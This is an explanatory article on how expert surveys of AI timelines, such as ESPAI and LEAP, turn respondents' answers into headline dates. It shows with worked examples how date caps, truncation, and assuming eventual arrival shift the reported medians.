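# Date caps and imposed probabilities in expert surveys of AI timelines

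## What the surveys ask and how answers become a date

In expert surveys of AI timelines, researchers estimate when artificial intelligence will reach some level of ability, usually the level at which machines could do all the work that people do now. The public mostly sees the result as a single year. To produce it, survey designers decide which answers to allow, and analysts decide how to combine the hundreds or thousands they receive. Some of these decisions are date caps, which limit how late an arrival date can count. Others impose a probability that respondents did not choose, such as a 100% chance that the machines arrive eventually.

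### Arrival as a spread of years

People who think carefully about when machines will do all human work rarely settle on a single year. One person may think it possible by 2035, more likely than not by 2050, and conceivable that it takes until the next century or never happens. A probability distribution over arrival years expresses these beliefs in numbers by giving each year a share of the probability and the rest to "never".

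Adding up the shares from now to a given year gives the probability that the event has happened by that year. Plotting this probability for each year gives a curve called the cumulative distribution function, or CDF. The curve never falls, because anything that has happened by 2040 has also happened by 2050. The height where it levels off is the eventual-arrival probability, the chance that the event ever happens.

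The median is the year in which the curve reaches 50%. A median of 2050 means the respondent sees a 50% chance that the event happens by then, though she might put only 2% on 2050 itself. If she thinks there is only a 40% chance that the event ever happens, her curve never reaches 50% and she has no median.

### Two descriptions of human-level AI

The longest-running survey of this kind is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four times since 2016. Each respondent gets one of two descriptions of the event. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) defines the first, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The second, full automation of labor (FAOL), applies the same idea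 to jobs and is reached when, for every occupation, machines could be built that do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

Both definitions concern feasibility, not adoption. A machine that could do a surgeon's work counts even if no hospital buys it. Respondents also ignore work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury.

The HLMI question is about tasks and the FAOL question is about occupations, but they also differ in other ways. Only the HLMI question includes an instruction to assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption, so every HLMI date is a forecast conditional on that assumption. A researcher who sees a real chance of a war that halts research has to set that chance aside. The FAOL question comes after a series of questions about particular jobs, including truck driver, surgeon and AI researcher. The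 two events look nearly identical, yet FAOL dates have been decades later in every round.

### From three numbers to a pooled curve

Each ESPAI respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability rather than a full probability curve. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), respondents are randomly assigned to supply either the years or the probabilities. In 2023, half of those who got the HLMI question saw a fixed-probabilities version, which asked how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half saw a fixed-years version, which asked how likely HLMI was within 10, 20 and 40 years.

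A hypothetical respondent in 2023 who gets the first version might answer 5, 20 and 50 years. Those answers put her CDF at 10% in 2028, 50% in 2043 and 90% in 2073. They don't specify the shape of the curve between those points or after 2073.

The analysts fill in the rest with the gamma distribution that comes closest to her three points. Gamma distributions are a family of smooth curves that start at zero and climb towards 100%. The match is good here. A gamma curve that crosses 50% at exactly 20 years passes 10% just before year 5 and 90% at about year 53, some three years later than she answered. Beyond her last answer, the curve comes entirely from the mathematical family.

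Then the analysts combine the respondents' distributions into one, a step known as pooling. For each year they read off the height of every individual curve and take the average. With *n* respondents and *F*ᵢ(*t*) for the height of respondent *i*'s curve in year *t*, the pooled curve is

*F*(*t*) = [*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)] / *n*

and the headline date is the year in which *F*(*t*) = 50%. For HLMI in 2023, *n* was 1,714 and the year was 2047.

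"The year experts expect AI" is the year when the average of the respondents' curves reaches 50%. No expert gave that average curve, and the year need not be any expert's own median. Suppose there were only three respondents, and their curves put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 90%, 40% and 20%. The average is 50%, so 2047 becomes the headline year, even though two of the three think HLMI will probably not have arrived by then.

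The 2016 survey shows the same thing with real answers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the survey, lists median answers for FAOL of 50 years to a 10% chance, 100 years to 50% and 200 years to 90%. The median answer for 50% therefore gives 2116, but the pooled FAOL curve crosses 50% in 2136, according to the figure Grace and colleagues use. Part of the gap may come from averaging whole curves instead of taking the middle answer. Another part probably comes from respondents who got the fixed-years version, because they never named a year and so affect only the pooled curve.

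A pooled curve also hides how far apart the individual curves lie. Published plots put a confidence band around the pooled curve, and the band was narrower in 2023 than in 2022. Grace and colleagues caution that it narrowed because the sample was larger, and that respondents' predictions had not converged. AI Impacts' later reanalysis of the same data, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, shows the disagreement by shading the region that holds the middle half of the individual curves. It also merges the HLMI and FAOL answers into one estimate, where earlier analysts had reported two.

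### The main surveys

| ESPAI round | Fieldwork | Respondents | Year of 50% chance of HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | June to August 2022 | 738 | 2060 |
| 2023 | October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |
| 2024 | December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 |

In 2016 and 2022 AI Impacts invited authors from two publication venues, which in 2022 were the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it added four more (ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and the journal JMLR) and wrote to everyone it could find an address for who had published at any of the six in the previous year. Of 20,066 addresses, 18,459 worked, and 2,778 people answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%. AI Impacts offered respondents $50 each. Authors from the four new venues held similar opinions to those from the original two, so adding venues does not explain why the HLMI date moved thirteen years earlier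 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

The survey's response rate was 15%. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methodology compares this with a 2003 analysis of 199 surveys, in which the median rate was 26% and surveys with over 20,000 invitees could expect about 10%. The 2016 round did somewhat better than 15%. Whether nonrespondents would have answered differently matters more for the date, and there is some evidence on this. Researchers who did their undergraduate degree in Asia were only 84% as likely to take part as the average invitee, and those who did take part expected HLMI sooner. A fuller sample would, if anything, have put the date a little earlier.

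*What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace 2022), the first report on the 2022 survey, gives the date as 2059, while the later journal paper gives 2060. The first report also gives the expected wait, which fell from 45 years in 2016 to 37 in 2022. The wait fell by eight years because the date moved two years earlier, from 2061 to 2059, and six years passed between the surveys.

AI Impacts published the fourth round in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian business site Portfolio reported the details in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 responses, about 10%. After it removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 remained. The pooled date was 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for FAOL. The survey's authors think researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented,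 because those companies publish less and less at the six venues. The answers were 21 months old when they came out, so the 2042 date reflects what researchers thought at the end of 2024.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) in 2022. The tournament brought together specialists in particular dangers and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in forecasting contests. They estimated the chance of various catastrophes over the coming century, argued with one another and revised their estimates. The institute recruited participants for the tournament rather than drawing them from a list of authors, so the XPT has no response rate to compare with ESPAI's.

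The same institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its experts as computer scientists, economists and technologists. Members of the general public also answer, and superforecasters took part in the wave that began in April 2026. One question in that wave was when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gives a 50% chance of this by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. Each group's date is the median of the years by which its members each see a 50% chance. ESPAI's headline date is instead the year in which an averaged probability curve reaches 50%, and the two methods can give different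 dates from identical answers.

### Capping dates and imposing probabilities

| Adjustment | What it does | Who can impose it |
|---|---|---|
| Clamping | Replaces every date later than the cap with the cap itself | Analyst, or a form that accepts no later date |
| Dropping late answers | Removes answers beyond the cap from the sample | Analyst |
| Truncation | Discards the probability beyond the cap and rescales the rest to 100% | Analyst, or a question that assumes arrival before the cap |
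| Assuming certain arrival | Sets the eventual-arrival probability to 100% | Either |
| Fixing the probabilities asked about | Lets respondents choose only the years | Questionnaire |
| Requiring a total of 100% | Makes probabilities across a list of outcomes add up | Either |
| Winsorizing probabilities | Replaces probabilities beyond a chosen floor or ceiling with that floor or ceiling | Analyst |

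The first three adjustments are easy to confuse, but they affect the same answers differently. Suppose five people give 2035, 2050, 2070, 2150 and 2300 as their medians, and the cap is 2100. The middle answer is 2070 and the average is 2121. Clamping changes the last two answers to 2100, which leaves the middle answer at 2070 but lowers the average by fifty years to 2071. Dropping the last two answers instead leaves three, and the middle answer becomes 2050.

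Truncation rescales a respondent's whole probability curve. If she gives 80% to arrival by 2100, the analyst discards the other 20% and divides the remaining probabilities by 0.8. Her new median is the year in which her original curve reached 40%.

The wording of a question often imposes a probability. A researcher who gives HLMI a 60% chance of ever existing has no accurate number to give when asked how many years until the chance reaches 90%. Elsewhere in ESPAI, respondents are explicitly told to assume that HLMI will exist at some point. They then give probabilities for five kinds of long-run outcome for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad, and cannot include their own estimate of the chance that HLMI never arrives.

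Analysts impose other probabilities after the survey has closed. A respondent to the fixed-years question can answer 30%, 45% and 55% and believe that her curve levels off at 60%, but the gamma curve that the analyst fits to those answers keeps rising toward 100%. Analysts may also winsorize the answers, so that with a floor of 1%, an answer of 0% becomes 1%. They have a reason to do this when they combine probabilities by multiplying them, since a single zero would make the whole product zero.

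Only the analyst's choices can be undone later. AI Impacts publishes the anonymized answers to the 2023 survey, so anyone who dislikes the gamma curves or the averaging can go back to the three pairs and try another method. A constraint in the questionnaire can't be undone, because nobody recorded what the respondent would have written without it. The best substitute is to give randomly chosen groups different versions of a question and compare the results, as AI Impacts does with the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities questions.

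## Capping late dates

Suppose five researchers each name the year by which they see a 50% chance that machines can do all human work, and they answer 2035, 2045, 2060, 2150 and 3000. The average is 2258, more than a century from any of their answers, mostly because of the year 3000. The other four answers average about 2072. An analyst who wants a usable average will be tempted to cap the dates, say at 2100, and can do so in several ways.

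| What the analyst does | Dates that remain | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2035, 2045, 2060, 2150, 3000 | 2258 | 2060 |
| Clamps at 2100 | 2035, 2045, 2060, 2100, 2100 | 2068 | 2060 |
| Drops answers after 2100 | 2035, 2045, 2060 | 2047 | 2045 |
| Drops the earliest and the latest answer | 2045, 2060, 2150 | 2085 | 2060 |

### Why clamping leaves the median alone

The median is the middle answer when the answers are put in order. Clamping changes 2150 and 3000 to 2100, which is still later than the median of 2060, so the median stays the same. It would also stay the same if the last researcher had written 2101 or 30,000. If the cap is *T*, clamping replaces each date *x* with min(*x*, *T*), the earlier of the two, and the median becomes min(median, *T*).

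There is a small exception when the number of answers is even. The median is then halfway between the two middle answers, so a cap that falls between them moves the later answer, and with it the median, to an earlier date. In a survey with hundreds of respondents, the two middle answers are usually identical or close, so this rarely matters.

The average, however, depends on the cap. In the example it is 2068 with a cap at 2100, 2098 with a cap at 2200 and 2158 with a cap at 2500, and the five answers give no reason to choose 2100 over 2500. Raising the cap by one year raises the average by a fraction of a year equal to the share of answers later than the cap, so the cap affects the average as long as any answer is later.

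If the cap is earlier than the median, clamping changes the median to the cap. This would have affected ESPAI's dates for full automation of labor. Grace and colleagues put the year of a 50% chance at 2136 in the 2016 survey, 2164 in 2022 and 2116 in 2023, and Portfolio reported 2098 for the 2024 round. If every respondent's curve were clamped to jump to 100% in 2100, the four dates would become 2100, 2100, 2100 and 2098, and the 66-year fall between the 2022 and 2024 rounds would appear as a two-year fall.

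The same cap would not change any HLMI date, because the latest is 2061. It would therefore also shrink the gap between the two questions, from 104 years to 40 in the 2022 survey, even though no respondent had changed their forecast.

### Why dropping moves the median

Dropping the answers later than the cap shifts the median earlier. If a share *q* of the answers is dropped, the new median is the old (1 − *q*)/2 quantile. In the example, *q* is 40%, so the new median is the old 30th percentile.

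ESPAI's raw answers give an idea of the size of this effect in a real survey. In 2023, respondents asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of FAOL gave a median answer of 70 years, or 2093, according to AI Impacts. The 15th percentile was 20 years and the 85th was 200, so at least 15% and at most half of the answers fall after 2100. Dropping them would move the median to somewhere between the 25th and 43rd percentiles of the original answers, or between 2043 and 2093. The individual answers would narrow this range. Clamping the same answers at 2100 would leave the median at 2093.

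A respondent who answers 3000 has told the analyst that she doesn't expect the machines this century, and the median uses only that part of her answer. She may not care much about the exact year. An analyst might want to drop her answer because it looks like she isn't taking the question seriously. But dropping such answers leaves a sample of people who expect the machines by 2100, so their median comes before 2100.

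Analysts who distrust extreme answers can remove the same number from both ends, which leaves the median unchanged. Grace and colleagues do something similar when they test whether the expected wait really changed between 2022 and 2023. They use Yuen's test, which compares the averages of two groups after trimming the highest and lowest answers from each. Among respondents who named years, the trimmed average wait for a 50% chance fell by 12.5 years for HLMI (confidence interval 7.6 to 17.4) and by 37.5 years for FAOL (13 to 62). So the shift towards earlier dates remains without the most extreme early and late answers. The interval for FAOL is wide, though, and the true fall could be much smaller or larger than 37.5 years.

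### Truncating a probability curve

Truncation applies to a probability curve, not to a list of dates. If *F*(*t*) is the original curve and *T* is the cap, the truncated curve is

*F_T*(*t*) = *F*(*t*) / *F*(*T*), for years up to *T*.

Dividing by *F*(*T*) makes the curve reach exactly 100% at the cap. The truncated median is the year in which *F_T*(*t*) = 1/2, and multiplying both sides by *F*(*T*) gives

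*F*(*t*) = *F*(*T*) / 2.

If a researcher gives an 80% probability that the machines will arrive by 2100, truncating her curve at 2100 puts the median in the year when the original curve reached 40%. If she gives only 40%, her original curve has no median before 2100, but truncation creates one in the year when the curve reached 20%. The analyst then records her as expecting the machines before 2100, even though she thinks they probably won't exist by then.

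The formula doesn't depend on what happens after *T*, so the truncated median is the same whether the missing probability belongs to 2101, 3000 or never. The same arithmetic applies to dropping late answers, with the share of people in place of the share of probability.

How far the median moves depends on how much probability lies beyond the cap and on how steep the curve is in the middle. ESPAI's pooled curves from 2023 are a good test, because the two questions have such different tails. In the version of the original analysis that AI Impacts reproduces, the HLMI curve reaches 20% in 2031, 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110. The FAOL curve reaches 20% in 2051, 50% in 2110 and 80% only in 2843. (The journal paper puts the FAOL median slightly later, at 2116.)

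Suppose an analyst truncates both curves at 2110. For HLMI, *F*(*T*) is 80%, so the new median is the year when the original curve reaches 40%. Linear interpolation between the 20% and 50% points puts this at about 2042, five years earlier than the original median. For FAOL, *F*(*T*) is only 50%, so the new median is the year when the original curve reaches 25%, which the same method puts at about 2061, 49 years earlier than the original median. The cap reduces the gap between the two medians from 63 years to 19.

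The five-year shift for HLMI is as large as the real change between the 2023 and 2024 rounds, when the pooled date went from 2047 to 2042. If an analyst truncated one round but not the other, readers could not tell from the two dates whether opinion had changed.

### LEAP's date of 2050

In the eighth wave of LEAP, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute worded a question in a way that truncated its panelists' answers. It first asked for the probability that a majority of the panelists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. It then asked in which year this would happen, if it does. The median expert gave a probability of 80%. The experts' median forecast for the year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

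The three dates describe a curve that reaches 100% at 2100, because the question assumes that the event happens by then. Multiplying by the 80% undoes the assumption:

- by 2039: 0.8 × 25% = 20%
- by 2050: 0.8 × 50% = 40%
- by 2065: 0.8 × 75% = 60%

On this calculation, the experts see a 40% chance by 2050. A straight line from 40% in 2050 to 60% in 2065 reaches 50% in about 2057. The same method gives the other dates, and the last known point is 80% by 2100.

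| Chance | Year, assuming AGI before 2100 | Year, without that assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2039 | about 2042 |
| 50% | 2050 | about 2057 |
| 75% | 2065 | about 2091 |

The early date barely moves, while the late one moves by 26 years. The straight lines probably make all three converted dates slightly too late. The experts assign less probability per year as time goes on, with 20 percentage points in the 11 years after 2039, 20 in the next 15 years and 20 in the 35 years after that, so the real curve rises faster at the start of each interval than at the end.

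The institute's write-up gives the 80% figure and states the condition in the text. But the heading above the result states that most experts expect AGI before 2100 and gives a median forecast of 2050, so a reader who quotes only the heading will miss the condition. The median superforecaster also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047. That implies a 40% chance by 2047 and an unconditional median some years later, but there is no good way to estimate how many years without their 25% and 75% dates.

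The Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90% of each job's economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of equivalent human labor. The forecast is for the year in which more than half of the panelists agree that such a system exists. They might take years to agree after it arrives, or still be arguing about the definition in 2100, so the remaining 20% includes some futures in which AGI exists. The definition also excludes physical work, so the date is a poor match for ESPAI's HLMI or FAOL.

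### What two separate medians can't show

A weakness of the conversion to 2057 is that it combines the median answers to two questions, 80% and 2050, which may have come from different people. Multiplying two medians doesn't always give the median of the products.

Suppose three hypothetical experts give probabilities of 100%, 80% and 40% that AGI arrives before 2100. Their probabilities that it arrives by 2050, if it arrives before 2100, are 90%, 50% and 10%, not necessarily in the same order. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. The table shows two ways to pair the six answers.

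| Chance before 2100 | First case: by 2050 if before 2100 | First case: overall chance by 2050 | Second case: by 2050 if before 2100 | Second case: overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| 80% | 90% | 72% | 90% | 72% |
| 40% | 10% | 4% | 50% | 20% |
| **Median** | | **50%** | | **20%** |

The middle expert sees a 50% chance by 2050 in the first case and a 20% chance in the second, but multiplying the medians gives 40% in both. The multiplication is exact if the experts rank in the same order on both questions, so that those more confident of arrival before 2100 also expect it earlier. It seems plausible that the LEAP experts rank in nearly the same order, since both answers probably reflect how fast a person thinks AI is progressing. But we can't confirm this from the medians alone, which is another reason 2057 is an estimate.

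With each expert's individual answers, an analyst could calculate the panel's median arrival year. For expert *i*, let *p*ᵢ be her probability of arrival before 2100 and *C*ᵢ(*t*) her probability of arrival by year *t* if it does arrive before 2100. Her unconditional curve is *F*ᵢ(*t*) = *p*ᵢ × *C*ᵢ(*t*). The analyst can find the year in which each expert's curve reaches 50% and take the median of those years. Experts with *p*ᵢ below 50% have no such year before 2100, but the analyst can record them all as "after 2100". This clamping does not change the median as long as these experts make up less than half of the panel.

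Averaging the conditional curves introduces another distortion. An expert who gives AGI only a 5% chance before 2100 still has to name a year, and a simple average gives her curve as much weight as anyone else's. Suppose she thinks that, if AGI does come before 2100, there is a 10% chance it comes by 2050. A colleague gives 95% for arrival before 2100 and 80% for arrival by 2050 if so. The simple average of their conditional probabilities is 45%. Averaging their unconditional curves first and truncating afterwards gives

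(0.95 × 80% + 0.05 × 10%) / (0.95 + 0.05) = 76.5%.

The second method weights each expert's conditional answer by the probability that expert gives to the condition. In this example, assuming arrival before 2100 makes arrival look earlier, while weighting the answers equally makes it look later. An analyst who has only the panel's conditional dates can't tell how much each effect has shifted them.

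### A mean wait of 784,000 years

ESPAI's raw answers show why someone would want a cap. The table gives how many years respondents in 2023 expected to wait, based on AI Impacts' published figures.

| Event and probability | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10% | 2 | 5 | 20 | 41 |
| HLMI, 50% | 7 | 20 | 50 | 1,310 |
| HLMI, 90% | 15 | 50 | 100 | 457,000 |
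| FAOL, 10% | 10 | 40 | 100 | 508,000 |
| FAOL, 50% | 20 | 70 | 200 | 784,000 |
| FAOL, 90% | 35 | 100 | 500 | 1,010,000 |

For a 50% chance of FAOL, the median wait is 70 years and the mean is about 784,000 years, which is useless as a forecast. Some respondents answered "never" or "infinity" where the form asked for a number of years. In 2023, Grace and colleagues replaced such answers with 100,000,000 years, according to their appendix. These replacements probably account for most of the mean.

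A few of these answers are enough to produce a very large mean. Four answers of 100 million among the 875 respondents to this version of the HLMI question would give a mean of about 457,000, which matches the mean for a 90% chance of HLMI. The mean for a 50% chance is only 1,310, and a single answer of 100 million would have pushed it above 114,000, so it looks as if nobody said that the chance of HLMI would never reach 50%. For FAOL, about half of the 774 respondents saw this version. Three such answers among roughly 390 would give a mean of about 770,000, close to the published 784,000.

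So about three people account for nearly all of the mean wait for FAOL, and how much they contribute depends on the number the analysts substituted for "never". If the analysts had used a billion years instead of 100 million, the mean would have been about ten times as long. In 2022 they used a different rule, replacing "never" with the latest year that any other respondent had given. A difference between the two surveys' raw means could therefore reflect the change in data cleaning as well as any change in opinion.

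Grace and colleagues report that their analysis was insensitive to the 100-million-year bound. This is because they take the headline date from the pooled curve. An individual curve that passes 50% in 100 million years is practically zero in 2047 or 2116, and would still be if the bound were a billion years. A respondent who answers "never" to all three questions lowers the pooled curve only by her share of the sample. The bound works much like clamping with a very distant cap, one far later than the headline date.

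Other cleaning rules also affect late answers. For example, when a respondent gave a number between 2000 and 3000 as the number of years to wait, the analysts treated it as a calendar year and converted it, so 2033 became ten years. Respondents must nearly always have meant a calendar year, and without the correction an answer of 2033 would have counted as a forecast for around the year 4056. But the rule would also have changed an intended answer of 2,500 years to 477.

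The analysts also excluded roughly 1,350 of the 17,793 sets of answers about milestones from the 2023 survey, mostly because the probabilities fell over time or because something was missing. They did not list late dates as a reason, but they excluded 568 sets for being incomplete. A respondent who thought the chance of FAOL would never reach 90% might have left that box empty, and the analysts would then have removed her years for 10% and 50% as well. If this happened often, they unintentionally dropped some late answers. People also leave boxes blank for many other reasons, such as impatience, and the 568 sets cover all the milestones, most of which were much easier than full automation.

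Using the geometric mean reduces the influence of very long waits but does not make a cap unnecessary. It multiplies *n* waits together and takes the *n*th root. Counting from 2026, the five dates at the start of this section are waits of 9, 19, 34, 124 and 974 years, and their geometric mean is about 59 years, or 2085. If the last researcher had answered "never" and the analyst had entered 100 million, the result would be about 590 years, and with a billion it would be about 940. A single answer of zero years would make the result zero. AI Impacts considered both arithmetic and geometric means for the ESPAI data and found that the median was the only workable way to combine the years themselves.

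A cap therefore fixes a problem that arises only when analysts average dates. Those who take medians of dates, or who average the heights of curves as ESPAI's analysts do, don't need one. AI Impacts has released the code for its reanalysis, so anyone can check how a cap would have changed the 2023 results.

### Surveys that keep the late probability

ESPAI's question about years already lets respondents answer as late as they like, since they type a number into a text field. On Metaculus, a website where anyone can post forecasts, a question about a date covers a fixed range of years, but its writer can leave the upper end open. Forecasters then spread their probability over the range and assign the rest to "later than this". If a forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance of arrival by the last year of the range, she assigns the other 30% to later dates, and the end of the range doesn't affect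 her median. If she thinks the chance by then is only 45%, her median is later than the range.

An open end of this kind gives no average date, because the remaining 30% could belong to the following decade or to never. But it does record *F*(*T*), which truncation discards. LEAP's pair of questions also records it, but readers have to do the multiplication themselves.

Even people who expect advanced AI soon can put substantial probability on late dates. In January 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, published forecasts for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans. Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance by 2027 and 90% by 2195, and Lifland gave 10% by 2028 and 90% by 2165. Truncating their curves at 2100 would discard more than a tenth of each forecaster's probability and make both medians earlier.

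Their organization, the AI Futures Project, also runs an online forecasting survey and combines the answers without a cap. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* uses the median of the forecasters' own medians for each question. For the 2025 survey, this gave 2030 for human-level machine intelligence, which the project describes as AIs being better than humans at every cognitive task, a narrower description than ESPAI's. Under this rule, a forecaster who answers 2150 has the same effect on the combined date as one who answers 3000. But the rule also discards the tails of each forecast, so the result would not reflect Kokotajlo's chance of a date after 2195 or distinguish him from someone with the same median who was certain of arrival by 2040.

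## Assuming that advanced AI will certainly arrive

An analyst who keeps every late date can still make AI look closer by assuming that it will eventually arrive. For example, a researcher might see a 40% chance that machines will never do all human work better and more cheaply than people. If the analyst describes the researcher's beliefs with a probability curve that ends at 100%, that 40% gets spread over future years.

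ESPAI's gamma curves assume that advanced AI will eventually arrive. Switching to another standard family would not help, because any distribution that covers only arrival years has to add up to 100% over those years. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) also used gamma curves in *Forecasting AI Progress*, for a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers. They note that the assumption is strictly speaking false, since respondents may think HLMI will never exist, and they advise caution about the far end of the curves.

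### A curve with room for "never"

The simplest repair is to split the forecast in two:

*F*(*t*) = π × *G*(*t*)

Here π is the probability that advanced AI ever arrives, and *G*(*t*) is the probability that it arrives by year *t* if it ever does. *G* rises to 100%, so *F* levels off at π. Setting π to 100% is the same as truncating the curve with an infinitely late cap, because it discards the probability of "never" and rescales the rest.

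The median is the year in which π × *G*(*t*) = 1/2, or

*G*(*t*) = 1 / (2π).

Suppose the researcher's π is 60%. She thinks that if the machines ever arrive, there is a 50% chance they will do so within 30 years and a 75% chance within 60 years, with the remaining probability halving every 30 years. This is an exponential curve, the simplest member of the gamma family, given by *G*(*t*) = 1 − 2^(−*t*/30). Her median is about 78 years away, when *G* reaches 0.5/0.6, or 83.3%.

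An analyst can leave out π, the expert's 60% probability that the machines ever arrive, in two ways. He might ask only when they would arrive if they ever did, and report her answer of 30 years without that condition. Or he might ask how likely they are to arrive within 30 years, get the correct answer of 30% (60% × 50%), and fit an exponential curve, 1 − 0.7^(*t*/30), that must eventually approach 100%.

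| Curve | Years to 10% | Years to 50% | Years to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own, with π = 60% | 8 | 78 | never |
| π set to 100% | 5 | 30 | 100 |
| Forced to 100% through her 30% at 30 years | 9 | 58 | 194 |

The second mistake is harder to notice because the fitted curve matches her probability at 30 years and stays close to her answers for nearby years. For the 10, 20 and 40 years used in ESPAI's HLMI question, her true answers would be 12%, 22% and 36%, and the fitted curve gives 11%, 21% and 38%. The differences become large later, and at 194 years the curve reaches 90% while she would say 59%.

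The closer π is to 50%, the more a change in it moves the median. With the same *G*, the median is 35 years away if π is 90%, 42 years if it is 80%, 54 years if it is 70% and 104 years if it is 55%. If π is 50% or below, there is no median. Two researchers who agree completely about the technical timetable can therefore give medians 50 years apart if one puts π at 70% and the other at 55%.

### What answers about fifty years can't settle

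ESPAI's answers about full automation of labor show the problem in real data. In 2023, according to AI Impacts, the median answers to the fixed-years version were 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20 and 10% within 50. Suppose one respondent gave exactly these three answers. Gamma curves with very different values of π fit them almost equally well:

| π | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 50 years | Years to 50% |
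|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 10% | 158 |
| 60% | 0.6% | 2.1% | 10% | 221 |
| 40% | 0.7% | 2.3% | 10% | never |

All three curves stay within one percentage point of her answers. Those answers specify where 10% of her probability goes, and the analyst's choice of π largely determines where the other 90% goes. ESPAI's method always uses the first row.

This matters much less for HLMI, because the headline date of 2047 was 24 years away when respondents answered, well within the 40 years that the fixed-years question covers. The FAOL date of 2116 was 93 years away, but the fixed-years question about FAOL stops at 50 years. If many of the respondents who got that question had a π below 100%, the true pooled date is later than 2116. The respondents who got the fixed-probabilities version reduce this error, since they named a year for 50% themselves.

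The same caution applies to what the fitted curves seem to show about the distant future. AI Impacts finds that most of the individual FAOL curves are close to 100% by 2500, and describes this as a majority who think FAOL is near-certain by then. Some respondents surely do think so, but those who got the fixed-years version gave no probability for any year after 2073. Fitting a gamma curve to their answers would have put most of their curves close to 100% by 2500, regardless of how likely they thought it was that FAOL would never arrive.

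### Asking for the year of a 90% chance

In the fixed-probabilities version, the researcher with a π of 60% can correctly answer 8 years for a 10% chance and 78 years for 50%, but no number of years is correct for 90%. She can write "never", leave the box empty, enter a very large number, or answer as if arrival were certain and write 100.

If a respondent writes that the chance of advanced AI will "never" reach 90%, ESPAI's 2023 analysis records her answer as 100 million years, but this hardly affects the fitted curve. A gamma curve that passes through her first two answers reaches 90% after about 300 years. By 100 million years it is at 100%, only ten percentage points above the recorded 90%, and no gamma curve can fit much better without missing her first two answers badly. The analysis therefore gives a date for a 90% chance even though she said it would never be reached.

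### How surveys have treated "never"

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) let respondents express doubt that HLMI would ever arrive. For each of three probabilities, they either selected a year up to 5000 or ticked a box marked "never". Its definition of HLMI was less demanding than ESPAI's, requiring only that it carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The survey ran in 2012 and 2013 and received 170 responses from participants at conferences on the philosophy of AI and on artificial general intelligence, members of a Greek AI association, and highly cited AI researchers.

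| Probability of HLMI | Ticked "never" | Median of the years named | Mean of the years named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 (1.2%) | 2022 | 2036 |
| 50% | 7 (4.1%) | 2040 | 2081 |
| 90% | 28 (16.5%) | 2075 | 2183 |

Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of the medians and means. For the median, this has the same effect as dropping late dates. If all 170 people answered the 90% question, the reported median of 2075 is the middle of 142 answers, so only about 42% of the whole sample named 2075 or an earlier year. Counting "never" as later than any year would move the median to about the 60th percentile of the years named. For the 50% question, it would move only to the 52nd percentile, so the median of 2040 would probably change little.

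The ticks also give information about π that the dates don't. Someone who ticks "never" for 90% but names a year for 50% has a π between 50% and 90%. If everyone who ticked "never" at one level also ticked it at every higher level, 2 respondents had a π below 10%, 5 were between 10% and 50%, 21 were between 50% and 90%, and 142 were at 90% or above. Taking the lowest and then the highest value in each range puts the average π between 82% and 96%. On these answers, most experts thought HLMI would very probably arrive someday, but assuming certainty would overstate the group's average π by 4 to 18 percentage points.

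Some respondents may not have used the "never" box carefully. An earlier question listed research approaches that might contribute to HLMI, and 17.8% of respondents, about 30 people, selected the statement that no method will ever contribute. Anyone who believes that should give HLMI almost no chance, yet only two people ticked "never" for 10%. The others must have named a year or skipped the question. Perhaps they meant that no single method would be enough.

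In other surveys, the share of respondents who choose "never" is much higher or lower, depending on the question. Müller and Bostrom also publish results from a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, where participants chose the earliest time at which machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of 123 people, 50 (41%) chose "never". But simulating every aspect of intelligence is harder than doing most jobs, and a single choice among five answers doesn't show whether someone who chose "never" put the chance at 0% or 40%. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni used a similar format in 2016 when he surveyed fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence about superintelligence. According to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh 2017), they could choose the next 10 years, 10 to 25 years, more than 25 years, or never, none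 of which properly expresses a π of 60%.

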